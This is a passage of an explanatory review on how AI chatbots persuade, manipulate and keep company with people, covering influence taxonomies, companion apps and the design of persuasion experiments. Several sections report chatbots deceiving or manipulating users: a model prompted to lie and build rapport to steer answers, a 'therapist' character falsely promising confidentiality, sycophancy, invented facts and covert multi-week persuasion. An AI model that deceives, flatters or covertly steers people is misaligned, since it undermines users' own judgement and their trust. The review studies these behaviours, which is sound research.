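# Persuasion, manipulation and companionship by AI chatbots: how they are measured and what they do to people

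## What persuasion, manipulation and companionship by chatbots mean

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on large language models, and hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week about recipes, homework, politics and their private troubles. Persuasion is any communication that aims to influence what a person believes or does. Companionship here means turning to a chatbot for friendship, emotional support or romance.

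Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked adults in the UK to read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the statement with a language model instructed to persuade them to take one side, and rated their agreement again afterwards. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average across conditions, agreement ended 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

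The other case happens outside an experiment. Someone opens the same app every night, describes what happened at work, and reads replies that refer to what they wrote the week before. Nobody has instructed this chatbot to change the user's mind, but after some months the user may ask it whether to quit their job or leave their partner, and may give its answer more weight than a stranger's.

### How the chatbots work

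A language model is a program trained on text, often hundreds of billions of words or more, to predict patterns in how people use language. This description comes from *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review by Jones and Bergen (2024) of research on persuasion by such models. After this training, a model continues whatever text it receives and is poor at conversation. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained several openly available models on 100,000 sample conversations so that the models could hold an open-ended dialogue.

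Post-training often involves a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Developers can use the scores to train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, or to choose among several drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues chose among drafts, using a reward model trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

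A system prompt is a block of instructions that a company or researcher places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers used a system prompt to give the model the sole goal of getting the participant to choose a particular answer. They allowed it to lie outright, forbade it to switch sides, and told it to build rapport and gain the participant's trust. The same model could have tutored the participant in the same subject if it had been given a different prompt.

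General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built to help with whatever the user brings. Companion products use a similar kind of model to portray a character with a name and a manner, and the app is designed around users returning to that character. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, offers a "friend" for free and charges for a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor". On Character.AI, users create the characters themselves from a description, a greeting and some example conversations. The term companion chatbot also covers a general assistant that somebody regularly uses for friendship, support or romance.

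### Kinds of influence

Much of the research on AI and manipulation builds on a taxonomy from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The taxonomy's widest category is influence. Persuasion is influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and it divides into rational persuasion and manipulation.

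A chatbot's output counts as rational persuasion if it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. For example, a chatbot might tell a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car. The traveller can check the timetable and reject the advice.

Manipulative output is just as likely to convince, but it also exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. For example, a chatbot manipulates a user who has told it about their anxiety if it exaggerates a rare danger so that they buy insurance. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from bioethics between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. Influence bypasses reason when the person is unaware of it.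 It counters reason when it stirs up a fear or desire that the person notices but that runs against their considered judgement.

Deception is a form of manipulation that works through a false belief. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that when consumer groups tested a "therapist" character on Character.AI, it assured the tester that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", although the company stored the chats and later put them up for sale. Plenty of manipulation involves no deception, such as pushing someone into a decision by making them feel guilty about something they really did.

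Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it leaves the person no real choice. For example, a message that threatens to have someone beaten unless they transfer money is coercive. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues regarded both coercion and exploitation by AI systems as largely hypothetical.

Nudging changes how options are presented while leaving all of them open. For example, a form may come with one box already ticked, or a doctor may give a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate. Papers classify nudging differently. El-Sayed and colleagues list changes to the "choice environment" among the mechanisms of persuasion and say that some of these are manipulative, such as a layout that hides the most relevant information. A later paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar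 and colleagues, 2026), classes nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it.

Philosophers disagree about what "persuasion" covers. Some use the word only for rational persuasion, so that a manipulated person has not been persuaded at all, while others include force and threats. Jones and Bergen, like El-Sayed and colleagues, use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, for practical reasons. A model instructed to change somebody's opinion will probably mix the two, and there may be no sharp line between them. For example, a case built only from true but one-sided facts could count as either. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

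Intention is a harder problem. A widely used philosophical definition describes manipulation as influence exerted "intentionally and covertly", and nobody has settled whether a language model can intend anything. The 2024 taxonomy avoids this question by focusing on an output's likely effect on its reader. Jones and Bergen examine the causes of the behaviour. Manipulative text may appear because the training data contained examples of it, because training rewarded it, or because the model was prompted to produce it, and researchers can investigate each cause without settling whether the model has intentions. Jones and Bergen also distinguish a model that gets facts wrong at random from one that can give true answers but gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them, which they call strategic deception. A definition based only on effects would miss this difference.

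Whether manipulation has to be covert is also disputed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot told to promote sponsored products led 61.2% of participants to choose one. When researchers labelled the products as sponsored and warned participants beforehand, 55.5% still did. When they told the chatbot to conceal its persuasive intent, the figure fell to 40.7%. Concealment made this chatbot less effective, probably because a hidden sales pitch has to be milder. Secrecy is a poor guide to how strong the pressure is, but it matters morally because people cannot object to pressure they do not see.

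### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which on many accounts wrongs them whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, provided the person can follow the argument (reasons given in technical language they cannot understand do not qualify). It can still cause outcome harm. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet may lead a vulnerable person towards an eating disorder, and good advice to give a child a nutritious meal can cause harm if, unknown to anyone, the child is allergic to an ingredient.

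A developer can control the process more easily than the outcome. Whether a chatbot should encourage calorie counting depends on the user, because it may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. But an evaluator can check the transcript to see whether the chatbot frightened or misled the user.

Akbulut and colleagues measured proxies for process harm and outcome harm in a study with 10,101 participants. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. Efficacy is a much looser proxy than propensity, because a high score shows that a model can influence people but not that it manipulated or harmed them. People may change their minds for good reasons, which is why the researchers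 call it "persuasive" and not "manipulative" efficacy, and a changed opinion harms someone only if it works against their interests. Experimenters cannot ethically do people serious harm to find out whether a model could.

### From ELIZA to everyday confidants

People confided in chatbots long before chatbots could converse well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA in 1966. The program looked for patterns in what the user typed and turned the user's own words into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Many early users reportedly believed that it understood them, even after hearing how it worked. The tendency to read human traits into simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. This tendency troubled Weizenbaum, who argued in a 1976 book that computers should never make important decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom.

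Replika built a business on the effect. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, says she began with a chatbot made from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. The app opened to the public in November 2017, had 10 million users by January 2023 and passed 40 million in 2025. The company kept considerable control over users' relationships with their chatbots. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred the app from using people's data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable users, and within days Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic talk. Many users who had romantic relationships with their chatbots protested. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

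Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened a test version in September 2022. Users could talk to fictional heroes, celebrities or invented therapists. By January 2024 it had 3.5 million visitors a day, most aged 16 to 30. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it barred under-18s from its chats in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

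The bankruptcy raised the question of who owns users' private conversations. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, and that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed it. On 2 December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and no account of a user under 18 will pass to the buyer. The court has set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If it approves, a company that did not exist before November will hold the record of these conversations and control how the characters answer.

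Meanwhile, much of the confiding has moved to general assistants. People who already used ChatGPT for work began to tell it their worries too, without downloading a special app or choosing a "partner".

### Trust, memory and repeated contact

In theory, the traits that make a chatbot good company also make it persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues list trust and rapport first among the mechanisms of persuasion. A chatbot can build these through politeness, shared interests, praise, mirroring the user's mood and statements about the relationship, all of which would suit a companion app. Their list also includes sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and memory, which lets a model use what a user has told it to fit its arguments to that person. Persuasion spread over months can also proceed in steps too small to notice. Jones and Bergen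 expect that people who treat these systems as colleagues or romantic partners may come to seek their advice and defer to them.

None of this by itself makes a companion chatbot manipulative. People also listen more readily to good arguments from someone they trust, and El-Sayed and colleagues place trust and rapport in the middle of their ranking of risks, well below deception. But they think warmth from a machine has an inherent problem, because an AI system has no feelings and no bond with anyone, so a chatbot that says "I missed you" is close to deceiving the user.

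Direct evidence on whether rapport increases a chatbot's influence is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier research in which building rapport with a dialogue program increased people's trust in it and its influence on them. But in an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a chatbot that was both warm and attentive to the user's context was no more persuasive than the baseline version. A single session may be too short to show how a relationship with a chatbot affects its influence.

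Most of the large experiments share that limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy stance supported it after one conversation with an AI system. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, and the researchers note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. When they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the average effect among those who responded had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. They suggest that such a chatbot's effect on opinion outside the laboratory may therefore depend on how often people talk to it.

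## How an experiment measures persuasion

Researchers usually measure how persuasive a chatbot is with a randomised experiment in an online survey. Two teams can report very different numbers for the same change of opinion, depending on the comparison they make and the scale they use.

### The standard design

The UK experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 707 political issues, are typical. Each participant passed a short writing test, received an issue at random and rated a stance on it from 0 to 100 by answering three questions. Several questions give a steadier rating than one because a careless answer affects the result less.

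A computer then assigned participants at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as stubbornness. Researchers can therefore interpret a difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise, according to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP.

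After two to ten exchanges with the chatbot, participants answered the same three questions again. The change between the two ratings includes more than the chatbot's effect, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and somebody who first answered unusually low will probably answer a little higher next time even if nobody argues with them. The control group's ratings change in the same way, so comparing the groups removes this source of error.

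Some teams ask participants the same questions again later. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In their later study with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months before asking again.

### From two ratings to one effect

The usual analysis is a regression, which fits an equation like this one to everybody's answers:

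post-rating = a + b × treatment + c × pre-rating + error

Treatment is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. The effect, b, is the average gap in final ratings between treated and control participants who started from the same rating. The number c measures how closely final ratings follow initial ones. The study with expert persuaders adds terms for the issue, the number of conversations a person has already had, and differences between individual persuaders and persuadees.

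In an invented experiment with 500 people in each group, the average rating after the conversations is 61 in the treated group and 52 in the control group. Ratings within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 points. Its standard error is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±3.1. The data are compatible with a true effect of about 6 to 12 points.

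Suppose that pre-ratings and post-ratings correlate at 0.8. The pre-ratings then account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the post-ratings, and the remaining spread is 25 × √0.36 = 15. The margin shrinks to about ±1.9. The estimate stays at 9 if both groups started at the same average. Without pre-ratings, the researchers would need almost 1,400 people per group for the same precision.

The first question may also influence the second answer, because people like to appear consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little or no such distortion across six studies. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), a much larger test with 13,163 people, found that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects by about 20% on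 average, but cut the standard error by a median of 49%. The effects shrank mainly among people who correctly recognised whether their answer had changed, which fits the idea that they were trying to be consistent.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend pre-ratings for most purposes. They tested short messages and changes of wording, so the 20% figure may not hold for conversations. If it did, chatbot experiments with pre-ratings would understate persuasion somewhat, with a real effect of 9 points appearing as about 7.

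### One result, several numbers

Suppose that in a different experiment, 55% of the treated group and 45% of the control group end up supporting a policy. The four figures below all describe that result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 55 − 45 | 10 percentage points |
| Relative increase | 10 / 45 | 22% |
| Odds ratio | (55/45) / (45/55) | about 1.5 |
| Persuasion rate | 10 / (100 − 45) | about 18% |

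The persuasion rate is the share of previously unconvinced people whom the conversation persuaded. Calculating it requires assuming that the chatbot drove no supporters away. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* uses the term differently, to mean the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product. That share includes people who would have chosen the product anyway, so the paper's 61.2% is not comparable with the 18% in the table.

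Researchers also divide effects by the standard deviation to compare results from different scales. The invented 9-point effect is 9/25, or 0.36 standard deviations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found the same standardised effect when a chatbot argued openly against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. On the study's five-point scale, the effect was 0.49 points, about 12% of the scale's length. When the researchers counted only whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect was 21 percentage points.

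The yes/no figure is larger because many people were close to the dividing line. Moving from neutral to mild support adds a vote, while moving from strong to mild opposition adds none. A 21-point effect on votes and a 12-point effect on a rating scale can therefore describe the same change in opinion.

### What the control group does

Most of the recent experiments have the control group chat about a neutral topic. Velez and colleagues, for example, had people discuss their impressions of autumn. Both groups then spend the same amount of time with a chatbot, so any difference between them comes from the persuasion.

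Comparing a conversation with a written message measures only what the conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o, and found that a conversation with the same model moved opinion 2.94 points further. They also describe this difference as "41% more persuasive", which sounds much bigger. Together, the figures imply that the text alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

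When the comparison group talks to a human persuader, the result measures how much more the AI persuades people than that person does. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and those people moved it 4.7 points more than a neutral chat. The models' effect is therefore about 8 points compared with a human persuader, or about 13 compared with a neutral chat. Neither figure measures the difference a chatbot would make in an election, where a voter who never talks to one may see a leaflet or an advert instead.

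### Anthropic's study of written arguments

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) describes an earlier and simpler experiment. The company chose 28 topics on which few people had firm views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and against each. Human writers and several versions of the company's Claude model wrote arguments of about 250 words for the claims. The human writers competed for a bonus. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. An argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over its three readers.

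Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Of the four prompts, the one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This is good evidence that careless clicking did not produce the main result. It is weaker evidence against politeness as the cause, because a polite reader might add a point to a rating about space exploration but not to one about the freezing point of water. Politeness is less of a problem for the comparison between models and human writers, since readers of both had the same reason to be polite.

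Most participants changed their rating by one point or not at all, and Anthropic suspected that people stayed close to their first answer. It also noted that it had tested single messages by amateur writers and had not followed up with participants. Later teams added live conversation, finer scales, control groups that rated the same issues, and follow-up surveys.

### Plans made in advance and choices that cost something

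A team that measures many outcomes can usually find one that looks impressive. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file a dated plan for the sample, outcomes and analysis before they collect data. Readers can later check the paper against the plan.

In the first experiment of *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) noticed that the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. They had not planned that analysis, so they preregistered it for a second experiment with 9,950 people and again found no correlation between the two effects. The second result makes the pattern more credible, but that experiment compared only eight persuasion strategies, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

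The same experiments measured behaviour with real consequences. Participants could sign an actual petition, and the researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. Participants could also donate part of a bonus, or click a button up to 100 times, earning a campaign group 3p per click. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study with expert persuaders, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give Save the Children. In the shopping experiment, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead.

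Such choices show more than a slider does, because a person has to give up money, effort or privacy to answer falsely. But they give up only a little, and someone who gives away 20p may not change their vote or their medication.

### Saying what the researchers want to hear

Participants may raise their second rating because they think the researchers want them to, which is called an experimenter demand effect. Participants can easily guess the aim of a persuasion chat. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, they rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than the neutral one.

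People who know what researchers expect do not necessarily act accordingly. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. Telling them did not change the measured effects. The political scientist Gaurav Sood objects in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) that the participants may not have been reading closely. If so, the result is less reassuring for chatbot studies, in which people spend several minutes writing replies and are probably paying more attention.

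Researchers can also create the pressure on purpose and measure its effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) presents a method for doing this. A persuasion study could tell some participants that the researchers expect high ratings and tell others that they expect low ones. The two sets of answers would then give plausible limits for what people would say without any pressure. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem and that the likely impact is limited.

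Follow-up surveys help too, because few people would keep up a polite answer for months. An effect that remains at follow-up shows that some of the original effect was real. But if most of it has gone, researchers can't tell from the follow-up whether the missing part was a sincere opinion that faded or only politeness.

### Drop-out and ceiling effects

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the experiment. If people quit because the chatbot annoys them, the average rating among the treated people who remain will be too high. Suppose that 5% of the treated group in the invented experiment leave, and that they would have rated the policy 20 points lower than those who stay. The true effect is then 8 points, not the measured 9.

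In the large UK experiments, between 1.7% and 5.0% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the missing final ratings with the initial ones, which assumes those people's views had not changed, and their main results held. In two of the studies with expert persuaders, more people dropped out of the conversations with humans than out of those with AI. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which involves removing the highest or the lowest ratings from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have kept the same share of people. The AI models were still more persuasive whichever ratings were removed. More people drop out of longer studies. About 19% of those whom Velez and colleagues assigned to a group did not complete the final survey.

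Experiments can also run into a ceiling effect, because somebody who already rates a policy at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg and colleagues picked policies with moderate support to leave room in both directions. The average effect was still larger among participants who had initially disagreed (15.2 points) than among all participants (9.4 points). A study that uses only arguments against participants' own views, like the one by Velez and colleagues, will therefore tend to report a larger effect than one that includes people who already agree.

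### Paid volunteers

Nearly all of these participants signed up to a survey website and took part for money. Two studies offer some evidence that the results apply more widely. Jordan and colleagues ran their six classic experiments on two volunteer panels and on a panel that recruits its members at random, and all six effects appeared in all three. For chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Neither check covers people who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger, and reweighting the sample by age or education can't make up for their absence.

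Paying participants also makes them more attentive. Velez and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation in a survey.

That average includes people who never encountered the argument. Assignment to the group raised the share who did by 51 percentage points, and dividing the average by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people the argument reached, still a fifth of the effect in the survey. They also read less of the argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. But the researchers paid participants to hold at least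 ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument than it would have had in ordinary use.

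## Predicting people and tailoring messages to them

Persuasion experiments usually report one average for everyone who talked to the chatbot. A chatbot might beat that average by choosing a different argument for each person. To do so, it would have to infer what someone is like from what they write, predict how such a person will respond, and use the prediction to write something more convincing than a standard message. These abilities are separate. A model may correctly infer that a user is a retired teacher but fail to predict which argument would persuade her. It may also persuade very well without any information about the user.

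### Inferring traits from what people write

Programs can predict facts or traits about a person from text they have written. Before chatbots became popular, researchers were training programs to estimate personality from Facebook likes, social media posts and credit card spending, as Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) recount in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that general language models could guess attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit posts without special training for the task.

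A prompt is now enough to have a language model predict what a person is like. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) uses a prompt that contains a person's response from a conversation and asks the model to score the person from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the model a whole chat and asks it to infer the user's habits, goals and background, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each guess.

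For a fact such as age, researchers can count the correct guesses. For personality, they compare the model's scores with the person's own questionnaire answers, and a small average error can mislead. If most people score between 3 and 4 on agreeableness, a program that answers 3.5 for everybody will rarely be far off, although it has learned nothing about anyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checked for this and found that many models' predictions stayed close to such averages. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. What people write does contain some information about their personality. *The AI interviewer* reviews work by Peters and colleagues, who inferred the Big Five traits from open-ended chats better than earlier purpose-built systems had.

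Chatbots are also more likely to describe a user's character than to state facts about the user. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) found that they left the user's place of origin blank in 60% of cases and the user's name in a third, but never declined to describe the user's personality or values. A confident description of someone's character therefore doesn't show that the model has learned much about them.

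### Forecasting answers and choices

Models can use a description of a person or group to predict how they would answer a question. These predictions are much more accurate for groups than for individuals.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the responses of many different Americans to each version of an experiment, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. Predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85. The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), confirmed that the correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, but found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated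 the size of the effects. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. Correlations were lower for 15 "megastudies", which each test many interventions at once, though about as high as those for experts' pooled forecasts.

Forecasts are less accurate when an effect depends on something else, such as who the participant is. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Tailoring a message relies on interactions, because it helps only if different people respond differently.

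Researchers can compare a survey forecast with the whole spread of real answers using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two to match. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a small model specialised for this task scored 0.045 on held-out questions from surveys of a familiar type. A statistical model based on demographics scored 0.051, and using the national figure for every group was already close, at 0.056. On new kinds of question, the general models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did better than the specialised one.

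Park and colleagues (2024) went further and simulated individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the model then predicted their answers to a large social survey with a "normalised" accuracy of 85%, compared with about 70% when it had only demographic facts. Normalising means dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. If somebody repeats 80% of their answers two weeks later and the model matches 68% of their original answers, its score is 68/80, or 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives later figures of 0.83 for simulations based on interviews and 0.74 for those based on demographics, a smaller gap, and only 0.66 for simulations of behaviour in economic games.

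Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts individual choices in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned an openly available Llama model on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments, and it predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than existing psychological models did. Predicting someone's next move in a gambling task from their earlier moves is narrower than predicting their opinion on taxes.

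Much of the models' apparent success at predicting individuals' answers comes from knowing what most people say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If support for a policy averages 60 and somebody answers 75, the deviation is +15. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions.

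Models predict individuals poorly even where people answer consistently. In a dataset where the same people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variance in deviations was stable. Nearly all of that stable variance was specific to particular questions, as when a person likes jazz and dislikes coriander, and models recovered about a tenth of it. Giving GPT-4.1 a full record of each person's earlier surveys, instead of demographics alone, raised the explained variance from 2.2% to 4.4%. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the full record, and two models trained further on human answers recovered less of the question-specific part than before. The exception was support for policies, where the model captured about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation.

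### How beliefs move during a conversation

A forecast of someone's final answer leaves out how their view changes during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their agreement after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

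The researchers then built a simulated person whose beliefs form a Bayesian network. This is a set of claims, each with a probability, joined by links that determine how a change in one affects the others. The claim that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, supports the claim that "social media are making people stupid". The simulation updates in three steps:

- A language model splits the persuader's message into separate points. For each one it records which belief or link the point concerns, which way it pushes, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
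- The program weights each point by its relevance and by the simulated person's susceptibility to that style, then nudges the probabilities up or down. A person set up as "logical" responds only to the logical part of a point.
- A language model writes the person's reply from the updated beliefs.

A language model acting as judge rated these simulated conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for conversations with real people and 65 for an ordinary language model playing the person. The network was hardly better than the ordinary model at predicting outcomes. When Moore and colleagues compared simulated beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model. Using one real person to predict another gave an error of 0.151. These differences are too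 small to show which method predicts better, and the comparison covered only 76 people and one proposition. The network is therefore a plausible account of how beliefs change, but it can't yet predict what a particular user will think after ten minutes.

### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Matz and colleagues wrote that it may have emerged in language models, and gave this as a reason to expect the models to tailor messages well. In a classic test of this ability, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the model has to predict where Sally will look when she comes back.

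A correct answer ("in the basket") is weak evidence that a model can influence anyone. The story includes every fact the model needs, but a real user leaves most of them out. The model also has to work out only what Sally believes, not what would change her mind, which depends on what she cares about and whom she trusts. And the puzzle is so famous that the model's training data may include many versions of it.

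A persuader also doesn't need a good model of its listener. In Moore and colleagues' work, ordinary language models playing the persuadee shifted more when someone just kept repeating that the proposition was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. That is a poor picture of how people change their minds, yet GPT-5 shifted real people's opinions. A model that fails a theory-of-mind test may still be very persuasive, so only measuring changes in people can show how persuasive it is.

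### The dispute over personalisation

Personalisation means adapting a message to what is known about its recipient. Matz and colleagues tested it in seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the first advert. Matching adverts to openness also worked, but matching them to agreeableness did not. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one of the phone adverts. They still rated a matching advert as more effective, but were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone.

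Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a similar result with real political adverts from Facebook, which people rated as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their views or behaviour. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy during conversations about charitable giving but had no consistent effect on donations.

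In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue for or against a position on a topic such as school uniforms, and measured their opinions before and after the debate. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. The information did not make human opponents more persuasive.

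The 81% figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human's, although that difference was not statistically significant. Personalisation therefore raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49% (1.81/1.22). The evidence for this smaller gain is weak (P = 0.04, from about 150 debates per condition).

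Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that tailored messages were no more persuasive overall than the best generic message. GPT-4 wrote single messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Compared with a control group, messages tailored to the reader's true attributes moved opinion 4.8 percentage points, the best generic message 6.2, and messages tailored to false attributes 3.1. The difference between the first two was not significant overall, but on sanctions against China the correctly tailored messages did clearly worse than the generic one (7.3 against 11.9 points). Tailoring to nine attributes was no better than tailoring to one.

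The large UK experiments on conversations had similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation, which increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study. The gain is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

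### Testing the explanations

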